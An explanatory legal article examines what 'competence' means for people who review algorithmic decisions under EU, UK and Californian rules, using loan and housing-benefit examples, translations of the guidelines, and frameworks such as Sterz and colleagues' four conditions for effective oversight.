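# Competence as a legal requirement for people who review algorithmic decisions

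## What does the law ask of a person who reviews an algorithm's decision?

In human review of algorithmic decisions, a person checks what a computer system has concluded about an individual and has the power to change it. Banks use it for loan applications, employers for job applications, public agencies for benefit claims, and online platforms for suspended accounts. Since 2018, legislators and regulators in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California have written rules that either require such a review or exempt organisations from other duties if they have one. Most of these rules also set a condition for the reviewer. Depending on the text, the reviewer must have "competence", be "qualified" or "trained", or know how to read the system's output, but none of the texts defines competence.

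The competence requirement exists because a reviewer who cannot tell a sound output from a faulty one will approve both, and the person affected then gains nothing from human review. It is less clear what the requirement means in a reviewer's daily work.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of 8,000 euros to replace her car. The lender uses a scoring system bought from a software company. The system processes her application form, the history of her earlier accounts, including any arrears, and public records of fraud and insolvency. It returns a score and the output "refuse the loan". That output is the recommendation, whether the lender's software would send the refusal automatically or wait for somebody to press a button.

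An employee of the lender opens the file. He is the reviewer, though statutes and guidance also use "overseer", "assessor" or "operator" for this role. His screen shows the application, the score, the recommendation and perhaps the factors that lowered the score. He can accept the recommendation or override it and approve the loan. He may also be able to ask the applicant for another document before deciding.

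Suppose that an unpaid bill from two years ago accounts for most of the reduction in the applicant's score, and that she attached a letter from the creditor confirming that she has since paid. To save this application, the reviewer has to know how much a settled debt still counts against a borrower (domain knowledge) and that the system does not process attachments (system knowledge). He also needs time to read the letter and the authority to override the system's decision, in practice as well as in the rules. If the lender's handbook allows overrides but his manager demands a written defence of every one, he has less authority than the handbook suggests.

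Even a reviewer with all of this may uphold the refusal because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists who studied pilots and cockpit automation distinguished two forms. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong output despite having contrary evidence, as when the reviewer reads the creditor's letter but still refuses the application because the score is low. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the system had recommended approval for an applicant with forged payslips, the reviewer might never have looked at them.

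The AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 14(4)(b) requires the makers of certain systems to build them so that the people who oversee them can remain aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The clause doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers resist this tendency, which they can still have even when they are aware of it.

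In the loan case, the lender is the deployer under the AI Act, meaning the organisation that uses the system and assigns the reviewer. The software company is the provider. The lender is also the controller under data protection law, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

### Before the decision, after a complaint, and over time

The lender can have a person review the decision before the refusal goes out, review it after the applicant complains, or monitor the system on an ongoing basis. Lawyers and managers tend to call all three roles "human in the loop", which obscures their different triggers and legal consequences.

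Whether a reviewer is involved before the decision determines which rules apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a typical example. European regulators treat the article as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the individual invokes it. They allow exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it, or where the individual has given explicit consent. If a reviewer takes a genuine part in the decision before a lender refuses a loan, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. The lender therefore has a strong interest in being able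 to say that its reviewer took a genuine part.

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Parliament rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, interprets that phrase in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO says the reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also consider the data and factors behind the decision, and be "suitably trained and qualified" to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.

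On the ICO's reading, a lender cannot rely on spot checks to show human involvement in every decision, because no human took part in the decisions that weren't checked. Designing the scoring system doesn't count as involvement in refusing an applicant either, since the engineer did that work long before her case. Nor does typing in the data, because the machine still makes the decision. The ICO gives a simple example of involvement that does count. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager looks at the data and then decides to issue a warning.

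Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal traits or behaviour. A credit score is a form of profiling. The ICO observes that profiling is often complex enough to make it hard for reviewers to explain or challenge the outcome. So the more a lender relies on the score to refuse credit, the more it needs a reviewer who can question the score.

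Review after a complaint begins when the lender has lawfully made a solely automated decision and the applicant asks for a human to look at it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this "human intervention" and warns organisations not to confuse it with "human involvement". By then the applicant should have an explanation of her own refusal, including which data the system processed, over what period, and which risk factors it identified. She sends in the creditor's letter as new evidence. The reviewer should have both the new evidence and the original data, and the lender must act on her request within one month, or within three if the case is complex and the lender tells her so in time. Spot checks fail here too, this time because the applicant must be able to start the review.

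The ICO also wants organisations to track the results of these reviews. If reviewers regularly change decisions when people challenge them, the system may have a fault. The two draft chapters differ slightly on what a reviewer should understand. A reviewer involved before a decision should understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks", but the list for a reviewer who intervenes after a complaint omits "logic". The drafters may not have intended the difference to matter. Taken literally, though, it means that a reviewer who handles a complaint needs to know less about the system than one involved before the decision.

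For police decisions in the UK, the amended *Data Protection Act 2018* normally gives people the same rights to information, to human intervention and to challenge the decision. Section 50C lets a police force set aside all of these rights where, for example, they would prejudice an investigation, but the force must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may not know about the decision or its reconsideration. In that case the reviewer is the main safeguard left, and there is no complainant to point out what the reviewer has missed.

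Continuous oversight concerns the system more than any one applicant. A risk manager at the lender who never decides loans might notice over several weeks that the system puts people with recently settled debts at a disadvantage, and have it stopped. Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must monitor how the systems operate. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Spot checks are a sensible method for this role, though they are useless for the other two.

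One employee can hold all three roles, and in a small firm probably will. The AI Act does not clearly separate the roles either. Article 14 is mostly about watching a system, but it also calls for an overseer who can disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, which is what the loan reviewer does. A deployer that trains people only to monitor dashboards has not prepared them to decide whether this woman should get her loan.

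### Where the word "competence" came from

The GDPR does not explicitly require a reviewer to be competent. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but does not specify how much human participation is enough to take a decision outside that category. The Article 29 Working Party addressed this in its guidelines on automated decisions and profiling (WP251), published in draft in October 2017 and in final form in February 2018. The Working Party brought together the EU's national data protection authorities until the European Data Protection Board replaced it in May 2018.

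The Working Party wrote that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". For example, if an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count, the oversight must be meaningful, and the organisation should entrust it to "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision", who should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing, how far humans are involved and at what stage.

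In the loan example, the guidelines are fairly clear at the extremes. Article 22 does not apply if the reviewer weighs the creditor's letter along with the score, because he has considered other factors in reaching the decision, but it does apply if he merely clicks "confirm" four hundred times a day. Between these extremes, much depends on the reviewer's "competence", which the Working Party did not explain. Readers still disagree over whether the word means skill at all or something closer to legal authority, as when a court is "competent" to hear a case.

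The guidelines are not quite consistent. A few pages later, in discussing review after a complaint, the Working Party asked for someone with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". It did not explain why it changed "competence" to "capability". The two words may be synonyms chosen for variety. If so, "capability" is some evidence that the Working Party meant personal ability, since the word is not used for a court's legal power to hear a case. This is a weak basis for a legal argument, but the text contains little other evidence.

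The phrase was already in the 2017 draft, and at least one law firm thought it set a high bar. Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR* told clients that a "qualified individual" would have to check the conclusion, and predicted significant bureaucracy because few people are qualified to assess fully how an algorithm works. Within two sentences, the firm had moved from "competence" to "qualified", and from changing a decision to assessing an algorithm. Neither change is in the guidelines, but both have appeared again in later rules.

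Such guidelines do not bind courts, but they show organisations how the authorities that enforce the GDPR interpret it. The idea that a reviewer should have both authority and competence became the model for much of what followed.

### How later rules word the requirement

The AI Act made the requirement law in its own right. Under Article 26(2), deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Two annexes set out which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists uses, including hiring, access to public benefits and the credit scoring of individuals, so it covers the loan case. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

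The sentence lists "competence" and "training" separately, so a certificate of attendance should not be enough by itself. If competence meant only training, one of the words would be redundant. The word "necessary" ties the standard to the task, but the sentence does not state what the standard is. Article 26, as published on the European Commission's site, contains no definition, and its third paragraph leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they put oversight into practice.

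Article 14 addresses the same matter through the provider, who must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to use it, override it, and stop the system. This is the fullest account in EU law of what an overseer should be able to do, but it covers only what the design must make possible. A reviewer may still not understand a scoring screen that was designed to allow the correct interpretation.

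Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where such systems are especially likely to be used.

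Article 4 sets a much weaker requirement that applies much more widely. It concerns the "AI literacy" of everyone who operates or uses AI systems on an organisation's behalf, whether or not the systems are high-risk.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Its Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee automated decisions about workers, and those staff must have the "competence, training and authority" they need to do so, including to override decisions. Unlike the AI Act, the directive also bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise mistreating these staff for doing their job. The drafters evidently thought that reviewers who feared for their own positions would rarely override a decision.

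Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users can complain to a platform that has removed their post or suspended their account. Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. This wording requires qualified staff only to supervise the decision, so a platform might satisfy it by having one qualified person supervise a team of unqualified ones.

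The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to a tool if a business uses it to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Human involvement takes a tool outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision. The rules do not use the word "competence", but they come closer to defining it than any of the European texts. However, they require knowledge only of the output, not of the field in which the decision is made, such as lending.

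In the UK, neither Article 22A nor the parallel section for the police mentions the reviewer's ability. It becomes relevant through the regulator's interpretation of the law. The draft guidance uses the phrase "suitably trained and qualified", while the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, from its work on recruitment, has the older wording, under which the test is whether a human has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter" a decision before it takes effect. Ministers could depart from this interpretation, because section 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* lets the Secretary of State specify by regulation cases in which human involvement is or is not meaningful. Article 22D of the UK GDPR contains a matching power.

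| Rule | Words used about the reviewer | Who owes the duty | Is competence defined? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as read in WP251 | "authority and competence to change the decision" (guidelines only) | Controller | No | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 4, as amended | "support the development of AI literacy" of staff | Providers and deployers | No; the Act defines AI literacy, but sets no level | 2 February 2025; new wording from 27 July 2026 |
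| AI Act Article 14(1)–(4) | Able to understand, interpret, override and stop the system | Provider | No, but lists abilities | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act Article 14(5) | Two people with "necessary competence, training and authority" | Provider, through design and instructions; deployer may not act without the check | No | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 26(2) | "necessary competence, training and authority", plus support | Deployer | No | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
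| Platform Work Directive Article 10 | "competence, training and authority" for the function | Digital labour platform, through national law | No | Transposition deadline 2 December 2026 |
| Digital Services Act Article 20(6) | "appropriately qualified staff" | Online platform, except small firms | No | 17 February 2024 |
| UK GDPR Article 22A | "meaningful human involvement" | Controller | Not mentioned | 5 February 2026 |
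| ICO draft guidance | "suitably trained and qualified" | Controller | In part: names what the reviewer should understand | Draft of 31 March 2026, not final |
| California rules on automated decision-making technology | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Business | In part: describes the knowledge | In force 1 January 2026; compliance by 1 January 2027 |

No rule in the table puts the duty on the reviewer. If the loan reviewer isn't competent to do the job, the lender is in breach for assigning it to him.

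The consequences for a lender with an inadequate reviewer depend on the type of rule. The GDPR, the UK GDPR and the Californian rules create no separate breach for this, but they treat the decision as automated. The lender has then made an automated decision without realising it, and probably without the notices, legal basis and complaint route that such decisions require. Under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, and under the provisions on platform work and online platforms, having a suitable reviewer is an obligation in itself, so a regulator could in principle find a breach even if every decision was right. An EU lender will eventually be subject to both kinds of rule for the same employee.

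### What applies in December 2026

The main EU provisions on reviewers of high-risk systems do not yet apply. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed their application to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow set-up of national authorities.

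They left the wording of both articles unchanged but rewrote Article 4. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they must instead take measures to support the development of that literacy. The new text adds that the obligation does not require them to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the recitals, stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and the burden fell hardest on smaller firms.

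That sentence gives a deployer little help as a defence when a regulator questions its reviewers, because it refers to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4. The European Parliament and Council softened that obligation but left "necessary competence" in Article 26(2) as it was. From December 2027, the lender must therefore take more care over the competence of the people who decide on loans than over how much its marketing staff know about AI.

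Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that installs its scoring system in 2026 and makes no significant design changes could therefore keep using it after December 2027 without having to assign a competent overseer under Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit the application of Article 14, but not Article 26, to AI in certain regulated products where product law already gives equivalent protection.

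The Commission may yet provide some explanation of "necessary competence", because the European Parliament and Council added Article 26 to the list of provisions on which it must issue guidelines.

Meanwhile, the GDPR still applies to the loan, and so does the sentence from 2018. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the Omnibus, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported in August 2026 that Parliament and Council were still negotiating them. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Platform Work Directive into national law. In California, businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

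In the UK, Articles 22A to 22D replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026, and the guidance on them is unfinished. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a change from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework built on safeguards, and notes that it is not retroactive. A lender that uses no sensitive data, such as health records, can now often refuse loans automatically without meeting one of the old exceptions, as long as it explains the decision and offers human review on request. Some lenders may conclude that they no longer need a reviewer before the decision, in which case the competence of whoever handles complaints will matter more.

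The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. The previous version stays available until the new one is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which is one reason for the guidance. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gave summer as the expected date for the final text. The text still seemed to be unpublished on 13 November 2026, when the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), listed "forthcoming" guidance on AI and automated decisions among the regulator's next steps.

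A statutory code of practice is to follow. It will carry more weight than guidance because courts must take it into account in relevant proceedings. Mondaq does not expect it to take effect before 2027. The regulator is still gathering material for the code, including through a call for evidence on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) that is open until 20 November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

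## What can "competence" mean in this requirement?

Legislators left "competence" undefined, so an organisation that needs a competent reviewer must first decide what the word means. It could mean at least four things: the legal power to change the decision, specialised knowledge, experience of this kind of work, or the mental capacity to do it.

Courts have not settled what competence means in this requirement. In rulings on Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam District Court followed the 2018 guidelines and treated a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human intervention. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, take these rulings as a sign that judges accept this standard, but find that it is still hard to define. The reviewer's competence would hardly matter if minimal human involvement were enough, as other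 scholars have concluded from German case law, but Lazcoz and de Hert reject that view.

### The Spanish authority's definition

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, published in March 2024 by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), defines a competent person as one whose authority or assigned task allows them to alter the outcome of the automated decision. Skill comes under a separate heading, "preparation and training", which covers the ability to evaluate the decision, the factors behind it and the limits of the system. The AEPD also wants organisations to check that the reviewer is independent and diligent, and has the means to do the job, such as information and time.

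The AEPD's example is a prisoner who applies for parole or for "third degree", a more open prison regime. The report on him includes an algorithm's prediction of whether he will reoffend. A prison officer may know the prisoner better than anyone else involved, but has no competence in the AEPD's sense, because the officer can't change the prediction or the judge's decision and only has to enforce that decision.

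The wording of the 2018 guidelines supports reading "competence" as a power. They require competence "to change the decision", and people change decisions by using a power. A drafter who meant skill might have written about competence to assess the decision. Lawyers also use "competence" to mean a power without explaining it. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* says that manual preparation, such as scanning documents, "without any decision-making competence of one's own" does not count as human involvement. He must mean the power to decide, since the exclusion would apply equally to an expert who only scanned documents.

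The power reading makes the guidelines' phrase "authority and competence" repetitive, because if competence is the authority to alter the outcome, the reviewer needs authority twice. A defender of this reading could answer that the two words refer to different powers. For example, a benefits official might have authority to overturn refusals in general but no competence over a claim from another district. Administrative law often divides officials' powers by territory and subject in this way. The AEPD can't easily give this answer, because it uses the word "authority" to define competence. Its introduction also lists authority and competence as separate things to examine, along with capacity, diligence and independence, without explaining how the two differ.

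Redundancy is weaker evidence against the power reading in the Working Party's guidelines than it would be in legislation, and lawyers write pairs like "null and void" out of habit. But Article 26(2) of the AI Act is legislation, and it lists "competence, training and authority" together. If "competence" meant power, "authority" would add nothing, and only "training" would concern the reviewer's ability. A deployer could then assign somebody who had attended a course and learnt nothing from it, which the legislators are unlikely to have meant. The AEPD's definition fits the Act badly, but that isn't a fair criticism of the AEPD, which was explaining the GDPR three months before the AI Act was adopted.

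In Spain, the AEPD's choice of label may make little practical difference, because an organisation that follows the whole post will check the reviewer's skill anyway. The label matters more if someone applies the post's definition to the guidelines, where no other word in the relevant sentence covers skill.

### The same sentence in French, Spanish and German

EU legislation is equally authentic in every official language, so courts compare the versions when one is ambiguous. Guidelines don't have that status, but their translators had to decide what "competence" meant, and their choices show how careful readers understood the word at the time.

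The French version keeps the two nouns and says the reviewer has "l'autorité et la compétence pour modifier la décision". This is no clearer than the English, because *compétence* can mean either skill or the legal power of an official or a court. The Spanish version uses adjectives to describe a person "autorizada y competente para modificar la decisión". A Spanish lawyer could easily take *competente para*, followed by a verb, to refer to legal power, because Spanish statutes describe the body entitled to decide a matter that way. This may be why the AEPD found its definition natural. But *autorizada* already means that the reviewer has been authorised, so this reading creates the same redundancy in Spanish as in English.

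The German translator chose "befugt und befähigt". *Befugt* means authorised, and *befähigt* means capable or qualified. The translator did not use *zuständig*, an ordinary German word for an official's legal competence. Of the three translations, only the German one separates power from ability, and it translates competence as ability.

It is unclear how much weight the German wording deserves, because the translation of that passage is careless. The English guidelines warn organisations against "fabricating" human involvement. The German version omits fabrication and tells organisations that they cannot avoid Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, which is nearly the opposite of what the Working Party meant. It also describes the qualified person as taking the decision, while the English describes them as overseeing it. The translator may not have chosen *befähigt* carefully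 either.

Article 26(2) gives translators less choice because it lists three separate items. The Spanish text requires "la competencia, la formación y la autoridad necesarias", and the French and German texts also list competence, training and authority separately. A Spanish deployer who applied the AEPD's definition to the Act would therefore find the same overlap between *competencia* and *autoridad* as an English-speaking deployer would between "competence" and "authority".

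So none of the translations requires the power reading, and the list in the AI Act counts against it in every language.

### Knowledge, and the ability to use it

If competence does not mean power, the obvious alternative is knowledge. The guidelines also say that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and a person who knows nothing about the subject cannot tell which data are relevant. The AI Act lists what a system's design must make possible, and most of the list concerns understanding the system and interpreting its output, which supports the same reading. The AEPD says that only a health professional in the relevant specialty can dispute an automated diagnosis with knowledge of the facts, though it treats this as a point about training.

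The texts do not specify what a reviewer should know, or how much. A benefits reviewer might need to know benefits law, the scoring system, or both. The AEPD mentions both, and adds that some reviewers need further training in the particular features of specific decisions.

A reviewer might also have knowledge but not use it, for example by passing a written exam on benefits law and then confirming every refusal on the screen. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary standards for industry, defines competence in its management system standards as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". Under this definition, a reviewer who doesn't apply their knowledge, or who applies it without achieving the intended results, is not competent.

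To use the ISO definition, somebody has to state the intended result. For human review, it is presumably that the reviewer overrides wrong recommendations and leaves correct ones alone. The definition's main attraction is that it would turn a vague legal word into something an organisation could measure. The definition does not bind anyone who interprets the AI Act, but European standards bodies are writing technical standards to accompany the Act, and they may well borrow from ISO.

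The ISO definition also gives competence a meaning distinct from training and authority, which Article 26(2) lists alongside it. The deployer provides training and grants authority, while competence is the reviewer's actual ability to do the work. This reading fits the Act's wording better than any other, although it covers more than knowledge alone.

### Experience

Lawyers and engineers have used the word "competent" for much longer in workplace safety, where its meaning usually includes experience. British employers must appoint competent people to help them comply with safety law. Under the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, a person is competent if they have "sufficient training and experience or knowledge and other qualities" to give that help properly. The nuclear industry uses the term "suitably qualified and experienced person".

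Human Factors 101's *Competence*, a practitioner's introduction, describes competence as the combination of skills, experience and knowledge that allows someone to perform "to a recognised standard on a regular basis". Training provides the foundations, but people become competent through consolidation and practice. This suggests an argument from the text of Article 26(2) that if competence means more than training, practice is the most obvious candidate for what it adds.

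It is not a strong argument, because the same legislators mentioned experience elsewhere in the Act. In Article 4, as adopted in 2024, they told organisations to take account of their staff's "technical knowledge, experience, education and training", but they left experience out of Article 26(2). Even the British definition, which does mention experience, contains an "or" that can be read as allowing knowledge and other qualities to make up for a lack of it, and the regulations do not give a number of years.

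Requiring reviewers to have experience of reviewing a system's recommendations would also create a practical problem. When a benefits office installs a new system, nobody there has that experience, so the office could not lawfully start using the system unless it counted experience of deciding claims by hand. That is a different task, because a caseworker who decides by hand doesn't start from a machine's answer.

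Experience also does not guarantee that a person is still competent. Human Factors 101 warns that competence declines when people do not use a skill regularly, and cites an account by Britain's rail regulator of how this happens. Beginners do not know what they are doing wrong. With training they become aware of their gaps, then learn to do the task with concentration, and finally do it almost automatically. They can then slip back into doing it badly without noticing, so the regulator recommends that employers keep reassessing them. *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, a Spanish article on human review under the GDPR and the AI Act, similarly calls for rigorous and continuous evaluation of how well human control works.

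A caseworker who has confirmed recommendations for five years could plausibly have slipped back in this way. Experience is therefore better understood as one way to become competent, and as some evidence of competence, than as the meaning of the word.

### The reviewer's state of mind

Doctors and lawyers also call a patient "competent" to consent to treatment if the patient has the mental ability to make the choice. In this sense, a reviewer's competence could be a lasting trait, such as the ability to weigh several pieces of evidence at once, or a temporary state, such as being alert enough to read the file.

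The texts offer some support for this. When discussing review after a complaint, the Working Party wrote "capability" instead of "competence", the word it had used earlier. *Befähigt* in the German guidelines can include mental fitness, and so can the "other qualities" in British safety law. The AEPD mentions "capacity" in its introduction, but nothing under its headings concerns the reviewer's mental condition, so it probably meant the ability to evaluate a decision.

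These grounds are weak, and nothing suggests that the drafters were thinking of mental capacity. Article 26(2) also concerns the choice of a person. A deployer normally makes that choice once, whereas a reviewer's alertness changes during the day. When a reviewer is too tired to think, the cause is often the number of hours or files the employer sets, which has little to do with whom it chose.

The AEPD treats workload as a question of means. Its example is a reviewer who is competent, qualified and well equipped, but who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. That is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour shift, and the AEPD concludes that it would not generally be feasible. The corresponding term in the AI Act is "necessary support", and a deployer that set such a workload could hardly claim to provide it.

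Under the ISO definition, mental capacity is still a precondition of competence, even though the word "competence" does not refer to it. A reviewer who is falling asleep, for example, has temporarily lost the ability to apply what they know.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can reduce risk if and only if that person meets four conditions.

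The person needs causal power, meaning that they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. They lack it if the stop button doesn't work or the organisation ignores their overrides by default. They need epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation, including the risk and which action would reduce it. They need self-control, so that they can choose any of the available actions and follow through. Someone may lack it if they are severely sleep-deprived, under the influence of drugs, or doing work so dull that anyone's mind would wander. They also need fitting intentions, because a reviewer who doesn't care about the risk, or wants to cause harm, will not reduce it. The paper's example is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and marks down well-ranked applicants of colour.

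Sterz and colleagues roughly define a person as competent at a task if they know what to do and are actually able to do it, which is close to ISO's definition. Because this already overlaps with several of the conditions, they treat competence as something that makes a person more likely to meet the conditions, not as a condition itself.

The power reading corresponds to causal power, but causal power requires more than a legal right. A reviewer may have the right to override a refusal and still lack causal power, because the payment system stops accepting changes before the reviewer has read the file. The knowledge reading corresponds to epistemic access, which also requires more than knowledge, since an expert whose screen shows only a score does not have it. The capacity reading corresponds to self-control. Experience has no corresponding condition. The paper lists "domain expertise" among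 the things that help with epistemic access and sometimes with causal power, so on its account a reviewer's years of work count only if they have produced expertise.

None of the four readings covers fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent in the AI Act either, because the Act regulates what people do, not what they want. They read Article 26(2) as requiring epistemic access and causal power, which further supports treating "competence" and "authority" as different things. The closest match for fitting intentions is the AEPD's heading on independence and diligence, which covers reviewers under pressure not to disagree with the system, for instance because the organisation has invested heavily in it or limits how many decisions they may dispute.

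Sterz and colleagues derived the four conditions through conceptual analysis and did not test whether reviewers who meet all four catch more errors than reviewers who meet two. They chose to leave words like "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, on the grounds that different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power. The conditions are therefore useful for finding out what a particular reviewer lacks, but they don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough.

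### Four people and one benefit refusal

Suppose a man claims housing benefit and a system recommends refusing him because his bank balance is above the savings limit. Most of the money is a back-payment of disability benefit, and his country's rules require the office to ignore such payments for a year. The letter awarding the payment is in his file. The system cannot distinguish back-payments from savings, so it counts the whole balance. Its recommendation is wrong, and a good reviewer would override it.

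Four people could review the claim, and all of them want to get it right. The manager has the authority to override any decision but has never handled a claim. The long-serving caseworker has handled thousands of claims but can only add a note to the file. The data scientist helped build the model but knows nothing about benefits law and cannot override decisions. The trained caseworker has two years' experience, knows the rules and the system, and can override decisions, but is in the tenth hour of a shift.

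| Possible reviewer | Power | Knowledge | Experience | Capacity | Missing condition of effective oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | No | Not of casework | Yes | Epistemic access |
| Long-serving caseworker | No | Yes, of benefits law | Yes | Yes | Causal power |
| Data scientist | No | Only of the system | Not of casework | Yes | Causal power and epistemic access |
| Trained caseworker, tenth hour | Yes | Yes, of both | Some | Doubtful | Possibly self-control and epistemic access |

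The manager sees a balance above the limit and confirms the refusal. The long-serving caseworker spots the award letter and writes a note, but the refusal goes out unless somebody with more power reads the note. The data scientist knows that the system counts all the money in the account, but doesn't know the law well enough to see why that matters. The trained caseworker would have caught the error at nine in the morning, but may skim past the letter by the tenth hour of work. It would be too strong to say that they have lost self-control, because Sterz and colleagues reserve that description for severe cases and list ordinary exhaustion as something that weakens self-control.

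Each reading on its own would allow an office to appoint someone who is likely to leave the refusal in place. The power reading would allow the manager, and the knowledge or experience reading would allow the long-serving caseworker, who would see the mistake but be unable to correct it. The capacity reading would allow even the data scientist.

"Competence" doesn't have to include all four qualities, because the laws also use other words that can cover some of them. Under Article 26(2), the requirement of authority rules out the long-serving caseworker and the data scientist. If competence means the ability to do the review, it rules out the manager and also the data scientist. Support, in the form of reasonable hours, would solve the trained caseworker's problem. The 2018 guidelines have only "authority and competence", so "competence" has to cover more there.

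The office might pair the manager with the long-serving caseworker, so that one supplies the power and the other the knowledge. This fits the guidelines poorly, since they call for "someone" who has both. Article 26(2) uses the plural, "natural persons who have" the three qualities, which most naturally means that each person has all three. Pairing can also leave nobody morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is responsible only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The manager did not know about the back-payment and the caseworker could not act on it, so if the note goes unread, neither is responsible for the refusal by this standard, though one might still blame the manager for not asking. It would be simpler to give the long-serving caseworker the power to override and teach them how the system treats money in the account.

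## What does a reviewer need to know about the subject and about the system?

The benefits office can let the long-serving caseworker override a refusal just by changing its own rules. Teaching that caseworker about the system is harder to plan, because somebody must first decide how much a reviewer needs to understand. Domain knowledge covers the subject of the decision, such as benefits law, lending or radiology, while system knowledge covers how the algorithm works, what data it uses and where it tends to fail. The two kinds of knowledge help reviewers find different errors, and few laws require both.

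### The errors that each kind of knowledge reveals

Some wrong recommendations look wrong to anyone who knows the subject. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives two examples. In one, an algorithm treats an exceptionally high amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has misplaced a comma. In the other, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment that morning. A reviewer can catch both mistakes from the facts of the case, without knowing anything about the algorithm.

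Domain knowledge helps less when the recommendation is plausible. The same draft mentions people whose address field is empty because their home address is protected. An algorithm may draw the wrong conclusion from the gap. If the screen shows only "high risk", an experienced investigator has no particular reason to doubt it. To catch the error, the investigator has to know both that the system treats an empty field as a warning sign (system knowledge) and that some people have a good reason to leave it empty (domain knowledge). The error over the housing benefit claim with the back-payment was of this kind too.

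A reviewer who knows only about the system can find faults in how it arrived at a recommendation. For example, its designers may have trained it on claims from before a change in the law, or on very few claims from self-employed people. Knowing this gives the reviewer grounds to distrust a recommendation about a self-employed claimant, but someone still has to apply benefits law to the claim to determine the right decision.

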